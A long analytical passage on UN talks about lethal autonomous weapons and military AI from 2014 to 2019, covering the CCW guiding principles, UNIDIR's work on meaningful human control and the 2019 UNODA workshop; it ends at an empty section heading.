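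AI researchers tried to speed up the process. More than 4,000 of them eventually signed a July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, and another letter followed when the formal group replaced the informal meetings. Belfield, who describes these letters in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), thinks researchers helped put the subject on the international agenda but notes that they had not secured a ban.

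### UNODA as secretariat and publisher

UNODA's staff ran the meetings. Its officials served as secretaries to the expert group in 2018, and Anja Kaspersen, the director of its Geneva branch, was secretary-general of the members' annual meeting in 2019. The work was precarious because some members paid their dues late. The United Nations' *Final report* (2019) includes the terms of a new voluntary fund to pay the convention's support staff until dues arrived.

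UNODA could shape the discussion more freely as a publisher. In November 2017, just before the group first met, it issued *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, number 30 in its Occasional Papers series. Izumi Nakamitsu, its head, wrote the foreword, and Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the group, wrote the introduction. Five specialists contributed chapters on law, security, robotics, ethics and military use.

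The contributors defined autonomous weapons differently and disagreed about whether they already existed. Nakamitsu wrote that autonomous systems were already in use in limited settings such as the open sea. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which covers missile defences and some loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until they find a target). Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, thought that the only fully autonomous systems in service were defensive. Yet he also described a weapon that is hard to call defensive, Israel's Harop, a loitering munition that can wait for up to six hours and then home in on radio emissions by itself.

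Davison's chapter in the UNODA volume was probably the most useful to negotiators, because it broke human control into stages. Engineers exercise some control during development, when they test a weapon and set limits on its use. A commander exercises more on activation, by choosing the task, area and duration. A supervisor may keep some during operation, by watching the weapon and calling off an attack. Davison argued that the third stage becomes necessary if the first two cannot ensure that an attack is lawful. A fixed gun that fires only at incoming rockets, supervised by an operator, might be used lawfully. This is much more doubtful for a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time, out of contact, because the commander will not know where or when it will strike.

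Arkin repeated his case that robots might behave better than soldiers, partly because a robot need not protect itself and so can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. He admitted that software capable of such restraint in battle was likely a decade or two away. Karolina Zawieska, a Polish researcher, replied to this line of argument in her own chapter. Armies develop weapons mainly to gain a tactical advantage, she wrote, so designers may see little reason to limit how deadly they are. She also rejected the common assumption that autonomous weapons are inevitable, since governments have yet to decide whether to deploy them. Her objection about motives seems stronger than her objection about inevitability, because enough governments could still decide in favour.

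### The eleven guiding principles

The expert group's first session concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. In August 2018 the group expanded such points into ten "possible guiding principles". It added an eleventh in August 2019, and CCW members endorsed all eleven that November.

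The first guiding principle is that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by the British organisation Article 36, objects that this adds nothing, because no government had claimed otherwise. Delegations disagreed about whether that law is enough, and the principle does not settle this. In 2019 some thought the law could deal with any challenge from autonomous weapons, while others thought the technology might create uncertainties that the law did not resolve.

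Another principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A related one requires states to ensure accountability by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Together they usefully rule out blaming the machine. They help less when the person who is formally accountable had little influence on events. Suppose that a ministry approves a munition that searches a whole province for a day, an officer launches it as instructed, and it destroys a school bus. Investigators can identify the officer from the chain of command, but it would be unreasonable to treat that particular strike as the officer's decision. Article 36 worries that armies will gradually accept such arrangements as normal.

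The principle added in 2019 comes closest to the central problem. It provides that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and that its "quality and extent" should depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. But the interaction may take place at "various stages of the life cycle", so one government could argue that careful programming and testing are enough, while another insists on an operator who can stop the attack. Delegations disagreed on this point, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The term "operational context" is also vague. Article 36 points out that it might mean the circumstances of one attack or merely that the navy will use the weapon at sea.

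The United States was the main proponent of a principle that states should consider how the technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law. Article 36 replies that commanders can always comply by choosing not to attack. That is true, but it does not fully answer the American argument, because a more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders if an army is going to attack anyway.

The remaining principles are mostly cautions. States should review new weapons, assess risks, guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and avoid hampering peaceful technology. They should also avoid "anthropomorphizing" the machines, a warning that Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, had given delegates in 2014. This warning has some practical value, because people who complain that a robot cannot judge proportionality may forget that the law requires the commander to judge it.

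None of the eleven principles sets a minimum of human control over an attack, and the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They were what governments could agree on, whether they wanted a treaty, preferred a political declaration, or thought existing law sufficient. France and Germany promoted the principles in a declaration through a group of states called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Article 36 thought this declaration allowed the two governments to say they had kept an earlier promise. In November 2019 CCW members told the expert group to use the principles in developing "aspects of the normative and operational framework" over the next two years. That phrase could describe preparations for a treaty but does not require one.

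### One model, two uses

Suppose an army trains a model to recognise self-propelled guns in aerial images. Of every 100 vehicles the model picks out, 95 are guns and five are lorries or farm machines.

The army first installs the model in a loitering munition. The munition circles, finds a vehicle that the model classifies as a gun, and dives on it without human approval. This falls within the CCW mandate because the weapon selects and attacks its own target. If the army launches 100 of these munitions and each finds a target, about five will hit the wrong vehicle.

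The army then runs the same model on surveillance footage at a headquarters. The model ranks the 100 vehicles by priority, an officer approves each strike, and an ordinary artillery crew fires. On the usual reading, this falls outside the mandate because a human makes the decision and the software is not a weapon. In April 2018 delegations discussed whether the mandate should cover "a learning system that offers options", but they did not settle the question.

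There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. The officer can compare the footage with other intelligence, knows where and when the shell will land, and can answer for the decision afterwards. With ten minutes for each vehicle, the officer might catch four of the five mistakes. But an officer who has to review all 100 vehicles in an hour has 36 seconds for each and might catch only one. The headquarters would then hit four wrong vehicles, compared with five for the munitions, but the mandate would cover only the munitions. An army could satisfy a rule against autonomous munitions by moving the model to the headquarters and hurrying the officer.

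A government could dispute whether the munition falls within the mandate, arguing that loitering munitions are existing rather than emerging weapons, or that one designed to destroy equipment is not "lethal", even though the crew inside would die. Meanwhile, the group's discussions had begun to touch on the headquarters. In 2019 some delegations observed that commanders need to understand "the algorithms that inform their decisions", a phrase that fairly describes what the officer is using.

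### The argument over the forum

Supporters of the CCW first cited its expertise. The European Union valued it as a place to gather "diplomatic, legal and military expertise", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014), and Gill thought its roots in humanitarian law made it ideally suited to the subject. The meetings gave this view some support, because they went into detail that a general debate in New York rarely would. In April 2018, for example, delegations examined a working defence against rockets and mortars, and plans for an underwater craft that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships before launching a torpedo.

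Another attraction of the convention was that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all took part, since a treaty without the countries most able to build the weapons might change little. The United States praised the convention for bringing together states with "diverse national security concerns". Critics answered that those countries also had a veto. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, found the 2019 report disappointing and the plan for further work unambitious.

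The consensus rule slowed even small decisions. Many delegations liked the idea of separate legal, technical and military working groups in 2019, but the members could not agree on the details and settled for devoting some days to each aspect. But the rule had not stopped them from adopting the original mandate within six months of the first debate. It also meant that Russia, China and the United States had all accepted the guiding principles. Their acceptance has some value, but it would have more if the principles had settled how much human control a lawful attack requires.

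The supporters' best precedent was the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre attributed its success partly to its simplicity, because it prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and lists no technical limits. He also thought a ban's chances depend on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. Blinding lasers had little military value, but autonomous weapons may have a great deal, since they can react faster than people and work without a radio link. They are also harder to inspect if only software distinguishes a permitted weapon from a prohibited one. The precedent shows that the CCW can act early, but it is weak evidence about whether powerful states will give up a weapon they want.

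Another objection was that the CCW deals only with war. Human rights law also governs force outside armed conflict, and Article 36 complained that the guiding principles do not mention that law. A police drone that fires rubber bullets into a crowd on its own initiative would fall outside the mandate, both because it is not being used in war and because the bullets are not meant to kill. Austria and Brazil had insisted in 2013 that the Human Rights Council and other UN bodies should remain free to act. The mandate does not prevent them from doing so, and the final guiding principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", not the only one. Still, governments that prefer to wait can point out that the CCW is already dealing with the subject.

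The convention is also poorly suited to protecting strategic stability, meaning the prevention of wars that start or grow through haste, accident or fear of a first strike. The CCW restricts weapons because of the harm they do to their victims, whereas Scharre was concerned about how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis. He recalled that in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit London by mistake, after which Britain bombed Berlin and Germany began the Blitz. Autonomous weapons could make such accidents larger, because every copy runs the same software, so many could fail at once.

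*Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) gave stability as one reason to continue the CCW talks, and delegations raised arms races and a lower threshold for using force in 2018. In 2019, some participants suggested that a government may feel less pressure to retaliate after losing a machine than after losing a crew. But none of the eleven principles deals with escalation. Scharre's examples of stabilising measures included crisis hotlines, which rival governments would normally arrange between themselves rather than through a protocol on a type of weapon.

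## UNIDIR's papers on autonomy and human control, 2014 to 2018

When CCW delegates held their first talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, many governments were still unsure what they needed to know. UNIDIR had begun a project in 2013 to help them, with funding from the Netherlands and Switzerland and later from Canada, Germany and Ireland. By the spring of 2018 it had published eight numbered papers, most of them under the title "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies". The institute wanted to give policy makers better concepts rather than recommend a policy. It most closely examined meaningful human control, a phrase the Advisory Board had heard from campaigners in 2013 and left out of its reports.

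### Why UNIDIR chose the term "increasingly autonomous technologies"

UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the first paper in the series, drew on a three-day meeting of experts that March. The participants included critics of the weapons such as Christof Heyns, who had called for a moratorium the year before, and Richard Moyes of Article 36.

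At the time, people called the subject "drones", "killer robots", "lethal autonomous robotics" and several other names. UNIDIR complained that the discussion shifted between objects, a characteristic (autonomy) and uses such as targeting. Some writers used the present tense to describe weapons that did not exist. UNIDIR chose the term "technologies" as the broadest available category, covering robots, other machines, weapons and weapon systems.

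The word "increasingly" reflects the view that autonomy is a matter of degree and belongs to particular functions, some of which a crew can switch on or off. Experts also disagree about how autonomous a given weapon is. Press reports often describe C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic, while others say a human approves every engagement. All these difficulties would complicate a rule written for a fixed class of robots.

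### The advice to policy makers

UNIDIR's first suggestion was to examine the conditions in which a weapon acts before arguing about thresholds of autonomy. Its list of variables included whether the system sets its own goals, how predictable it is, how often it communicates, how good its sensors are and where it may operate. Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, operate with very little real-time human control. But they are defensive, fire at objects rather than people, and usually have little else nearby to hit. UNIDIR thought this combination explained why such systems had caused little debate in over 30 years. The same freedom of action in a crowded city would be much harder to accept. Governments could therefore start with the functions that worried them and leave definitions for later, since a technical definition adopted too early would be easy to get around.

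The Advisory Board gave nearly the opposite advice that year, urging states to begin with definitions. Its members are UNIDIR's trustees, so the disagreement is some evidence that they did not dictate the institute's conclusions.

UNIDIR also wanted governments to look at why armed forces were interested in autonomy. Machines can take on dangerous or dull work, react quickly and perhaps save money. The institute doubted some of these benefits. An army that needs fewer mechanics may need more programmers, and it has to outbid private companies for them. Many armed forces were also centralising decisions about attacks because a badly chosen strike can be politically damaging, and generals who do not let a captain make such decisions have little reason to leave them to a machine. Civilian industry added separate pressure by developing more uses for autonomy than any army needed.

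UNIDIR was wary of letting inventors set the agenda. It cited the historian David Edgerton, who has argued that promoters of new technologies define how people discuss them. Governments then seem to have to adopt a technology completely or reject it, when they could combine people and machines. UNIDIR preferred to ask about consequences. For example, an army might introduce a weapon at sea or in a desert and gradually move it into towns without a new legal review.

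The paper ended by warning about convenient shorthand, including the word "lethal", which some CCW delegations also questioned later. It said that sorting weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop might distract from the quality of the human's decision, which could already depend on data that machines had collected and interpreted. UNIDIR was more hopeful about the term "meaningful human control", especially if states tied it to "attacks", a term that humanitarian law already defines.

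### The origin and content of meaningful human control

Concern about human control is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". Robotics critics meeting in Berlin warned in 2010 about losing such control, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive used the words "human control" when defining semi-autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's second paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), credited the campaign group Article 36 with coining the full phrase. In March 2012, the group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later, its critique of British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), made the ban part of a broader demand for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

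The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is there because a human can be present without deciding anything. In a May 2014 memorandum for CCW delegates, Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. According to the group, meaningful control requires that the people planning an attack know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects to predict what will happen. The weapon should search a small area for a short time, so that this information stays accurate. Someone should be able to suspend or cancel the attack, and the person who decides on it remains responsible for the legal judgement.

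Article 36 tested these requirements on weapons already in service. A sensor-fused munition searches an area for something like the heat of a tank's engine and fires at the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander controls it mainly by choosing where and for how long it searches. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can also search for targets on its own with radar, but in Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to monitor it until impact.

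The words "individual attacks" also matter. Commanders have to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution to each attack, so Article 36 wanted human control over each attack as well. UNIDIR noticed that others were dropping those words and speaking of control over weapon systems or their critical functions. This changes the demand considerably, because a navy can control a gun by testing it, maintaining it and deciding when to switch it on, without anyone considering a particular shot.

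Supporters quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control", and by 2016 campaigners were including it in their definition of the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control.

### An approach to the discussion

UNIDIR saw advantages in the phrase. Diplomats could discuss it without a technical education, and it would not go out of date with each new generation of software. It also allowed for discussion of ethics, which delegates tended to neglect when they talked only about engineering or law. But the institute called it an approach to the discussion and "not a solution" to the technical, legal and moral questions.

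One reason was that governments could interpret the phrase in different ways, just as they later did with the guiding principle on human-machine interaction. It also does not settle what should happen when an enemy jams the radio link, or when two sides' machines fight too fast for people to follow.

The practical measures that might define human control also have weaknesses. States have previously limited how long a weapon may act alone, in a 1907 convention on sea mines and in the CCW's rules on landmines. But UNIDIR pointed out that an operator could reactivate a robot each time its permitted period ran out, and that nobody could easily check whether an underwater vehicle out of radio range had stopped. Limits on location face the problem that soldiers have always used weapons in places their designers did not intend. Since no machine works perfectly, states would also have to decide what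 rate of unlawful attacks, if any, they could tolerate.

The institute compared two alternatives. The first was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with humanitarian law. Engineers can test this in principle, but the test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and a programmer might have to replace a legal judgement with a crude rule such as treating every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant. The second was to require human intent behind every lethal attack, which leaves open whether a designer's or programmer's intent would be enough. UNIDIR thought meaningful human control included both ideas, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, highlighted this overlap in its summary, *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014).

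### Twenty seconds to approve a target

In a hypothetical case, software at an army headquarters marks a house as an enemy command post. An operator sees an aerial photograph and a confidence score of 90 per cent, and has 20 seconds to approve or reject a strike before the next target appears. The operator is plainly in the loop while making 180 decisions an hour.

The operator's position is the same as in Article 36's fire-button example, except that this operator also sees a photograph. The photograph shows the roof of the house but not who is inside, and the score indicates how closely the house matches a pattern but not why. In twenty seconds, the operator may notice a playground next door but does not have time to ask when the picture was taken or telephone an analyst. The operator can reject the strike but has almost no way of finding a reason to. Investigators could later use a log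 to trace the decision to the operator, although whoever set the pace and chose the software probably had more influence on the result.

The same 20 seconds can be enough if the operator has watched a missile launcher in an empty desert for two days, knows the weapon's blast radius, and uses the time to confirm that no other vehicle has arrived. If the operator can still divert the missile during a one-minute flight to the launcher, they have another chance to intervene. A legal minimum number of seconds would therefore be a poor rule, but a very short interval is a good reason to ask what the operator knew beforehand.

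If the operator at the headquarters also received half a page of intelligence about each house, two governments that both believe in meaningful human control could disagree about whether that was enough. The phrase raises the right questions about information, time, intervention and responsibility, but the governments would still have to agree on a standard.

### Definitions follow concerns

In 2016 CCW members asked their new expert group to identify the characteristics of LAWS and work out a definition. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer that Germany helped fund, argued that a government's preferred definition depends on what it is worried about. Someone who thinks machine killing violates human dignity will want a definition that covers weapons aimed at people. Someone who fears an accidental war may care more about fast machines that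 attack unmanned ships or satellites, even if nobody dies at first.

UNIDIR applied the same reasoning to the choice of forum. By placing the subject in the CCW, states had framed it mainly as a question of whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law. Within that frame, the legal objection disappears once engineers show that a weapon meets the standard, even if concerns about dignity or arms races remain. UNIDIR suggested that states decide which concerns the CCW could handle and find other forums for the rest. It also noted that the talks had focused much more on weapons that move and act than on autonomy "at rest", such as software that helps select targets or calculate proportionality.

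Governments had been defining autonomous weapons by their technology, by the human's role or by the tasks the machine performs. UNIDIR thought states could combine these approaches if they agreed first on the role they wanted humans to keep, then on the tasks where autonomy might threaten that role, and only then on technical features to require or avoid.

The primer compared six working definitions. Their differences are easiest to see when they are applied to one weapon, such as a munition that finds and attacks radars by itself but has an operator who can watch and recall it.

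| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would the recallable radar-hunter count? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets matching set criteria, and humans cannot stop the attack after launch | No |
| France | It has no human supervision or link to the chain of command, and probably learns by itself | No |
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | No |
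| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| United States | It selects and engages targets after activation without further intervention, even if an operator can override it | Yes |
| Switzerland | It partly or fully replaces a human in tasks governed by humanitarian law | Yes |

The Dutch, French and British definitions exclude most or all weapons now in service, so a government using one of them could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns. The Swiss definition is so broad that it might include almost any modern weapon that relies on a computer. UNIDIR made both criticisms, even though the Dutch and Swiss governments had paid for the first papers.

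UNIDIR also found a possible loophole in the American definition of autonomous weapons, which depends on whether a human or the machine selects the target. A commander could "select" all the vehicles in a district, launch a weapon to find them, and call it semi-autonomous. UNIDIR's general remedy was to adopt a broad definition first and then decide which of the weapons it covered needed rules. This is sensible, but a state that expects the whole category to be regulated will resist a broad definition from the start.

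The argument that definitions follow concerns is persuasive, but governments also have interests, as UNIDIR acknowledged. A ministry may start with the weapons it wants to keep and then find a concern that fits. A state's definition is therefore better evidence of what it is prepared to regulate than of its actual concerns.

### Ethics, accidents and AI

The remaining papers dealt with concerns that the CCW's legal discussions tended to leave out. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015) argued that ethics and social values are close to the core of the subject, because facts about law and technology do not by themselves produce sound policy. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) examined the sea, which policy makers had paid little attention to and where experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first.

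UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) made the most important addition to the debate. Much of the debate had concerned who would be responsible if a machine broke the law. UNIDIR asked what would happen if a weapon harmed people unintentionally, despite careful design and training. It relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a fault in one part immediately affects others. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their understanding of the plant.

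Machine learning makes such surprises harder to prevent, because engineers cannot fully inspect what a trained system has learned. UNIDIR repeated a story, possibly apocryphal, about a program that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. A more optimistic school of thought points to the good safety records of air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews. UNIDIR doubted that their methods would transfer to weapons that operate largely out of human sight while an enemy tries to confuse them.

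People tend to accept a computer's answer and not look for contrary evidence, especially under time pressure, as with the operator who has 20 seconds. This habit, known as automation bias, makes adding a human to the loop an unreliable safeguard. UNIDIR feared that operators would become "designated scapegoats" for machines they could not reasonably understand. It discussed a ban or moratorium until states agreed on safety standards, but thought this unlikely and suggested that the CCW should at least include accidents in its talks.

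The eighth paper, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), explained AI to delegates. It distinguished intelligence, the ability to find the best way to a goal, from autonomy, the freedom to act on it. A chess grandmaster with tied hands, for example, is intelligent but has no autonomy. Machines do not become autonomous just by becoming more intelligent, because people decide how much freedom to give them. This distinction has held up better than the paper's account of the technology, which described every existing AI system as confined to a narrow task.

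Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, criticised the primer for beginning with rapid advances, such as DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and coming to AI's limits later. In *Unpriming the pump*, Suchman (2018) objected that Go has a clear goal and a closed set of rules, whereas war has neither, and that delegates most needed to understand the limits. Progress since 2018 has been fast enough to justify UNIDIR's opening. Her point about war still matters, however, because a commander may be unable to predict how even a more capable model will behave when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

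### Objections to meaningful human control

The most common complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it is vague. UNIDIR conceded that "meaningful" is subjective but replied that humanitarian law already uses terms it does not define, including "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair defence of putting the phrase in a treaty, but it is less reassuring if governments can endorse the phrase without changing anything. Article 36 (2015) reported that Britain maintained its weapons would always be under human control and no new law was necessary. The group's 2014 memorandum had asked states to explain how they controlled the weapons they already owned.

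Paul Scharre also observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW in May 2014. Either those standards were too strict or governments had been too relaxed about some of their weapons. UNIDIR proposed studying why systems like Phalanx had caused so little concern, which seems the right way to find out which was true.

Another objection is that existing law suffices, so the amount of human control should not matter if a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. UNIDIR replied that this assumes the law already contains every relevant ethical judgement. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* likewise found that anxiety about losing control extends beyond whether such weapons are legal to whether they are acceptable at all. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019)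 held that human control is also necessary to ensure compliance with the law. Someone who cares only about lawful results can reject the ethical argument, but still has to show that a machine will produce those results in untested circumstances.

The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the language of its 2012 directive. UNIDIR considered "judgment" a more passive word than "control", and noted that the directive left open what would count as appropriate. A good argument for the US wording is that an operator may have full control of a weapon and still approve every strike by reflex, without exercising judgment, as the 20-second case suggests. But a commander can also judge carefully and launch a weapon that then does something else. A rule probably needs to require both control and judgment, because they address different failures.

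Some governments argued that control is spread over design, planning and use. The Dutch wrote of control in the "wider loop", and a British paper of August 2018 described human control across weapon development and targeting. Article 36 partly agreed, since its own examples depended on how engineers programmed a missile and where a commander aimed it. But it worried that armies would stretch the area and duration of an "individual attack" until control over it meant very little. UNIDIR added that the technology does not guarantee that humans will keep the planning decisions, because armies can automate those too.

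By 2023 the expert group had considered defining autonomy by the human's role in using a weapon rather than by the weapon's technical features, according to UNIDIR (2023). This is close to the starting point that the institute had recommended in 2017. The group's draft text of May 2025 combined the two sides' preferred nouns in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft did not use "meaningful", and "context-appropriate" is closer to the American adjective.

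## The 2019 New York workshop on the militarisation of AI

The CCW's expert group and most of UNIDIR's early papers dealt with weapons that choose their own targets. In August 2019, UNODA and two American research organisations held a workshop in New York on military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders, sorts surveillance footage and schedules repairs. The organisers drew on a disarmament agenda that Secretary-General António Guterres had published the year before.

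### The Secretary-General's agenda of 2018

Guterres launched the United Nations' *Securing Our Common Future* (2018) at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018. Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda* summarises its three priorities as weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and new military technologies. Guterres called the text a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic document that commits nobody. He wrote that he did not mean to impose specific measures on states, but he gave his own staff a list of tasks.

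Guterres worried that weapons were changing faster than the rules for them. He thought autonomy and remote operation could make war seem free of casualties, so that governments would use force more readily. He wanted states to be more open about their legal reviews of new weapons, and asked UNODA and UNIDIR to organise an informal exchange of experience. In the meantime, he wanted states to be slow to acquire any weapon that might not comply with the law.

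The agenda's passage on human control contrasts autonomous weapons with older automated ones, such as landmines and the German V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War, whose actions Guterres described as "reliably predictable". The V-1 is an odd example, because those aimed at London could land miles off target. A landmine is predictable only in the sense that it will explode when anyone steps on it. Still, the soldier who lays it knows what will set it off, whereas engineers may not know how a trained model will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

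Guterres promised to help states draw up "political or legally binding arrangements" to keep humans in control of the use of force at all times. UNA-UK took his launch speech as support for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons. In the agenda he was more guarded, reporting that a growing number of states wanted a ban and that others thought existing law sufficient, and leaving room for an outcome other than a treaty.

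In a single sentence of the same passage, Guterres went beyond weapons and called for "broader consideration" of autonomy and AI in "other military systems", and of how to govern them and reduce the risks. He set no task for this work, and the promise that follows concerns only the use of force.

Guterres supported several companies that had declared that others should use their technology only for peaceful purposes. He recalled the 1955 appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which started a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and promised to work with scientists, engineers and companies on "responsible innovation". He also wanted the private sector to be more involved in the UN's disarmament work.

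Most of the workshop's main themes had already appeared in an article by Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, from about May 2018. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, republished it as *Making sure AI is harnessed for good*. Nakamitsu admitted that she had known little about AI when she took the job a year earlier. She now expected armed forces to use it in command and control as well as in weapons, "possibly even in nuclear arsenals", and she listed accidents, miscalculation and escalation among the dangers. She wanted governments to examine responses ranging from industry codes of conduct to binding treaties.

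The agenda also promised a report on science and technology that the General Assembly had requested in 2017, according to UNODA without a vote. That report, A/73/177, treated AI as one of several technologies of military interest. A United Nations draft resolution welcoming it lists AI and autonomous systems first, ahead of biology and chemistry, missiles, space, electromagnetic technologies and materials. Guterres's report two years later, United Nations (2020), described its subject as technology relevant to "the means and methods of warfare". In the law of armed conflict, "means" are weapons and "methods" are ways of fighting, so the annual reports could also cover military AI that is not a weapon. The Assembly has requested a new report every year since.

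### The meeting and its report

UNODA held the workshop with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a policy organisation in Iowa. Switzerland funded the workshop, as it had funded UNIDIR's first papers on autonomy, and the hosts thanked two Swiss foreign ministry officials for their "thought leadership". Experts from governments, companies, universities and research institutes met for two days at UN headquarters to discuss how AI would affect armed forces. The hosts considered this mix of participants the project's unique feature because technology companies were becoming more important to security.

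The proceedings, UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contain a summary of the discussion and papers by American, Russian and Chinese authors. The cover date, August 2019, is presumably the month of the meeting, since a footnote in the summary cites a web page consulted that November. UNODA dates the publication to 3 June 2020.

Melanie Sisson, a defence specialist at the Stimson Center, wrote the summary, which the center also published separately as *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. Her main finding is that the consequences of military AI for peace and security were still largely unclear. Nobody knew where armed forces would use AI or for what, and this uncertainty made people afraid. She therefore thought it important "to not be alarmist".

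That was reasonable advice in 2019, when much of the discussion consisted of forecasts. But it is one-sided, because a government can underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it, and Sisson does not suggest how to tell which is happening. She herself lists many risks and describes them as "not small".

### Assisting a decision and taking one

Participants wanted to be precise about what they meant by AI, and above all to distinguish "machine-assisted decision making" from "machine autonomy". Sisson does not define either term, but a supply depot can illustrate the difference. Software that detects a brigade running short of fuel and recommends sending ten tankers is assisting a decision, because an officer can refuse. If an enemy jams the depot's radio and the software dispatches the tankers without anyone's approval, it is acting autonomously. The software is not a weapon in either case,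 so autonomy in this sense extends well beyond LAWS.

Sisson herself soon blurs the distinction between AI that assists decisions and AI that acts autonomously. She expects armed forces to use AI "to assist with decision making", but she includes in this systems that take over the whole process, for instance when communications fail or in cyberspace, where events move too fast for people. Under the workshop's distinction, those systems are autonomous. The difference matters for policy because an officer with enough time can check advice, but people have to set an autonomous system's limits beforehand.

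### The risks

Sisson observes that autonomous weapons get most of the public attention because they are easy to imagine. The workshop spent much of its time on decision aids, which are harder to imagine and which the CCW talks had barely discussed.

A decision aid can give a commander better control over an operation, but it can also weaken that control if nobody understands how it works. Its users then cannot tell whether it is performing as intended and may miss errors. Some errors will be accidental, and others may come from hacking or "data poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the data that a system learns from.

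Suppose an army trains a program to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. For a year, a rival hides its launchers under striped nets, and the army's analysts mislabel them as farm sheds. The program learns to classify striped nets as sheds. It passes its tests because the test photographs have the same wrong labels, and the army discovers the mistake only when the rival fires a missile from one of the supposed sheds.

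Faults also become harder to trace when armed forces connect several AI systems, as Sisson thought they probably would. If one program identifies objects, another ranks them as threats and a third proposes where to send forces, a commander sees only the proposal. If the first program misreads a photograph, the commander may receive a confident recommendation to move a division. Participants also debated whether attackers could use AI to corrupt command systems, including those that warn of a nuclear attack.

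Participants also feared that users who could not understand a complex system would simply trust it, and so would be even less likely to notice its errors. This is plausible, but people can also distrust a machine that is right, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Training officers to be suspicious of software would therefore lead them to reject correct outputs instead of accepting wrong ones, unless they could also check it.

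Speed leaves less time for any check. Sisson describes leaders who act quickly on a computer's summary because they want to outpace an opponent or fear that the opponent is faster. That pressure makes automation bias more likely. Combat might eventually move too fast for anyone to understand, which could make a war more destructive.

The pressure can build even if nobody wants it. The leaders of two rival governments might each allow themselves 30 minutes to consider a report of an attack. If one government buys software that lets it respond in ten, the other may buy the same software for fear of losing its forces while its leaders deliberate. Each side then has 20 minutes less to discover that a report is false, and neither has gained an advantage. If only one government slowed down, it alone would risk losing its forces, so the two have good reason to discuss the problem.

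Arms racing worried the participants more than terrorists or lone attackers did. Sisson identifies three dangers. Past races led governments to spend heavily and badly. A race also reinforces itself, because each side sees the other's new capabilities as a threat. Finally, armed forces and companies were still learning what AI was good for, so competition could tempt them to field insufficiently tested systems and hide their work. Secrecy would add to the suspicion, since a government that cannot see what its rival has built will tend to assume the worst. These were predictions, and Sisson cites no accident that an AI race had already caused.

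Participants were less concerned about lone attackers because they did not think such people could use AI on a large scale. This judgement looks weaker now, since within a few years UNODA was running a programme on the misuse of civilian AI whose concerns included "malicious non-state actors".

### The benefits

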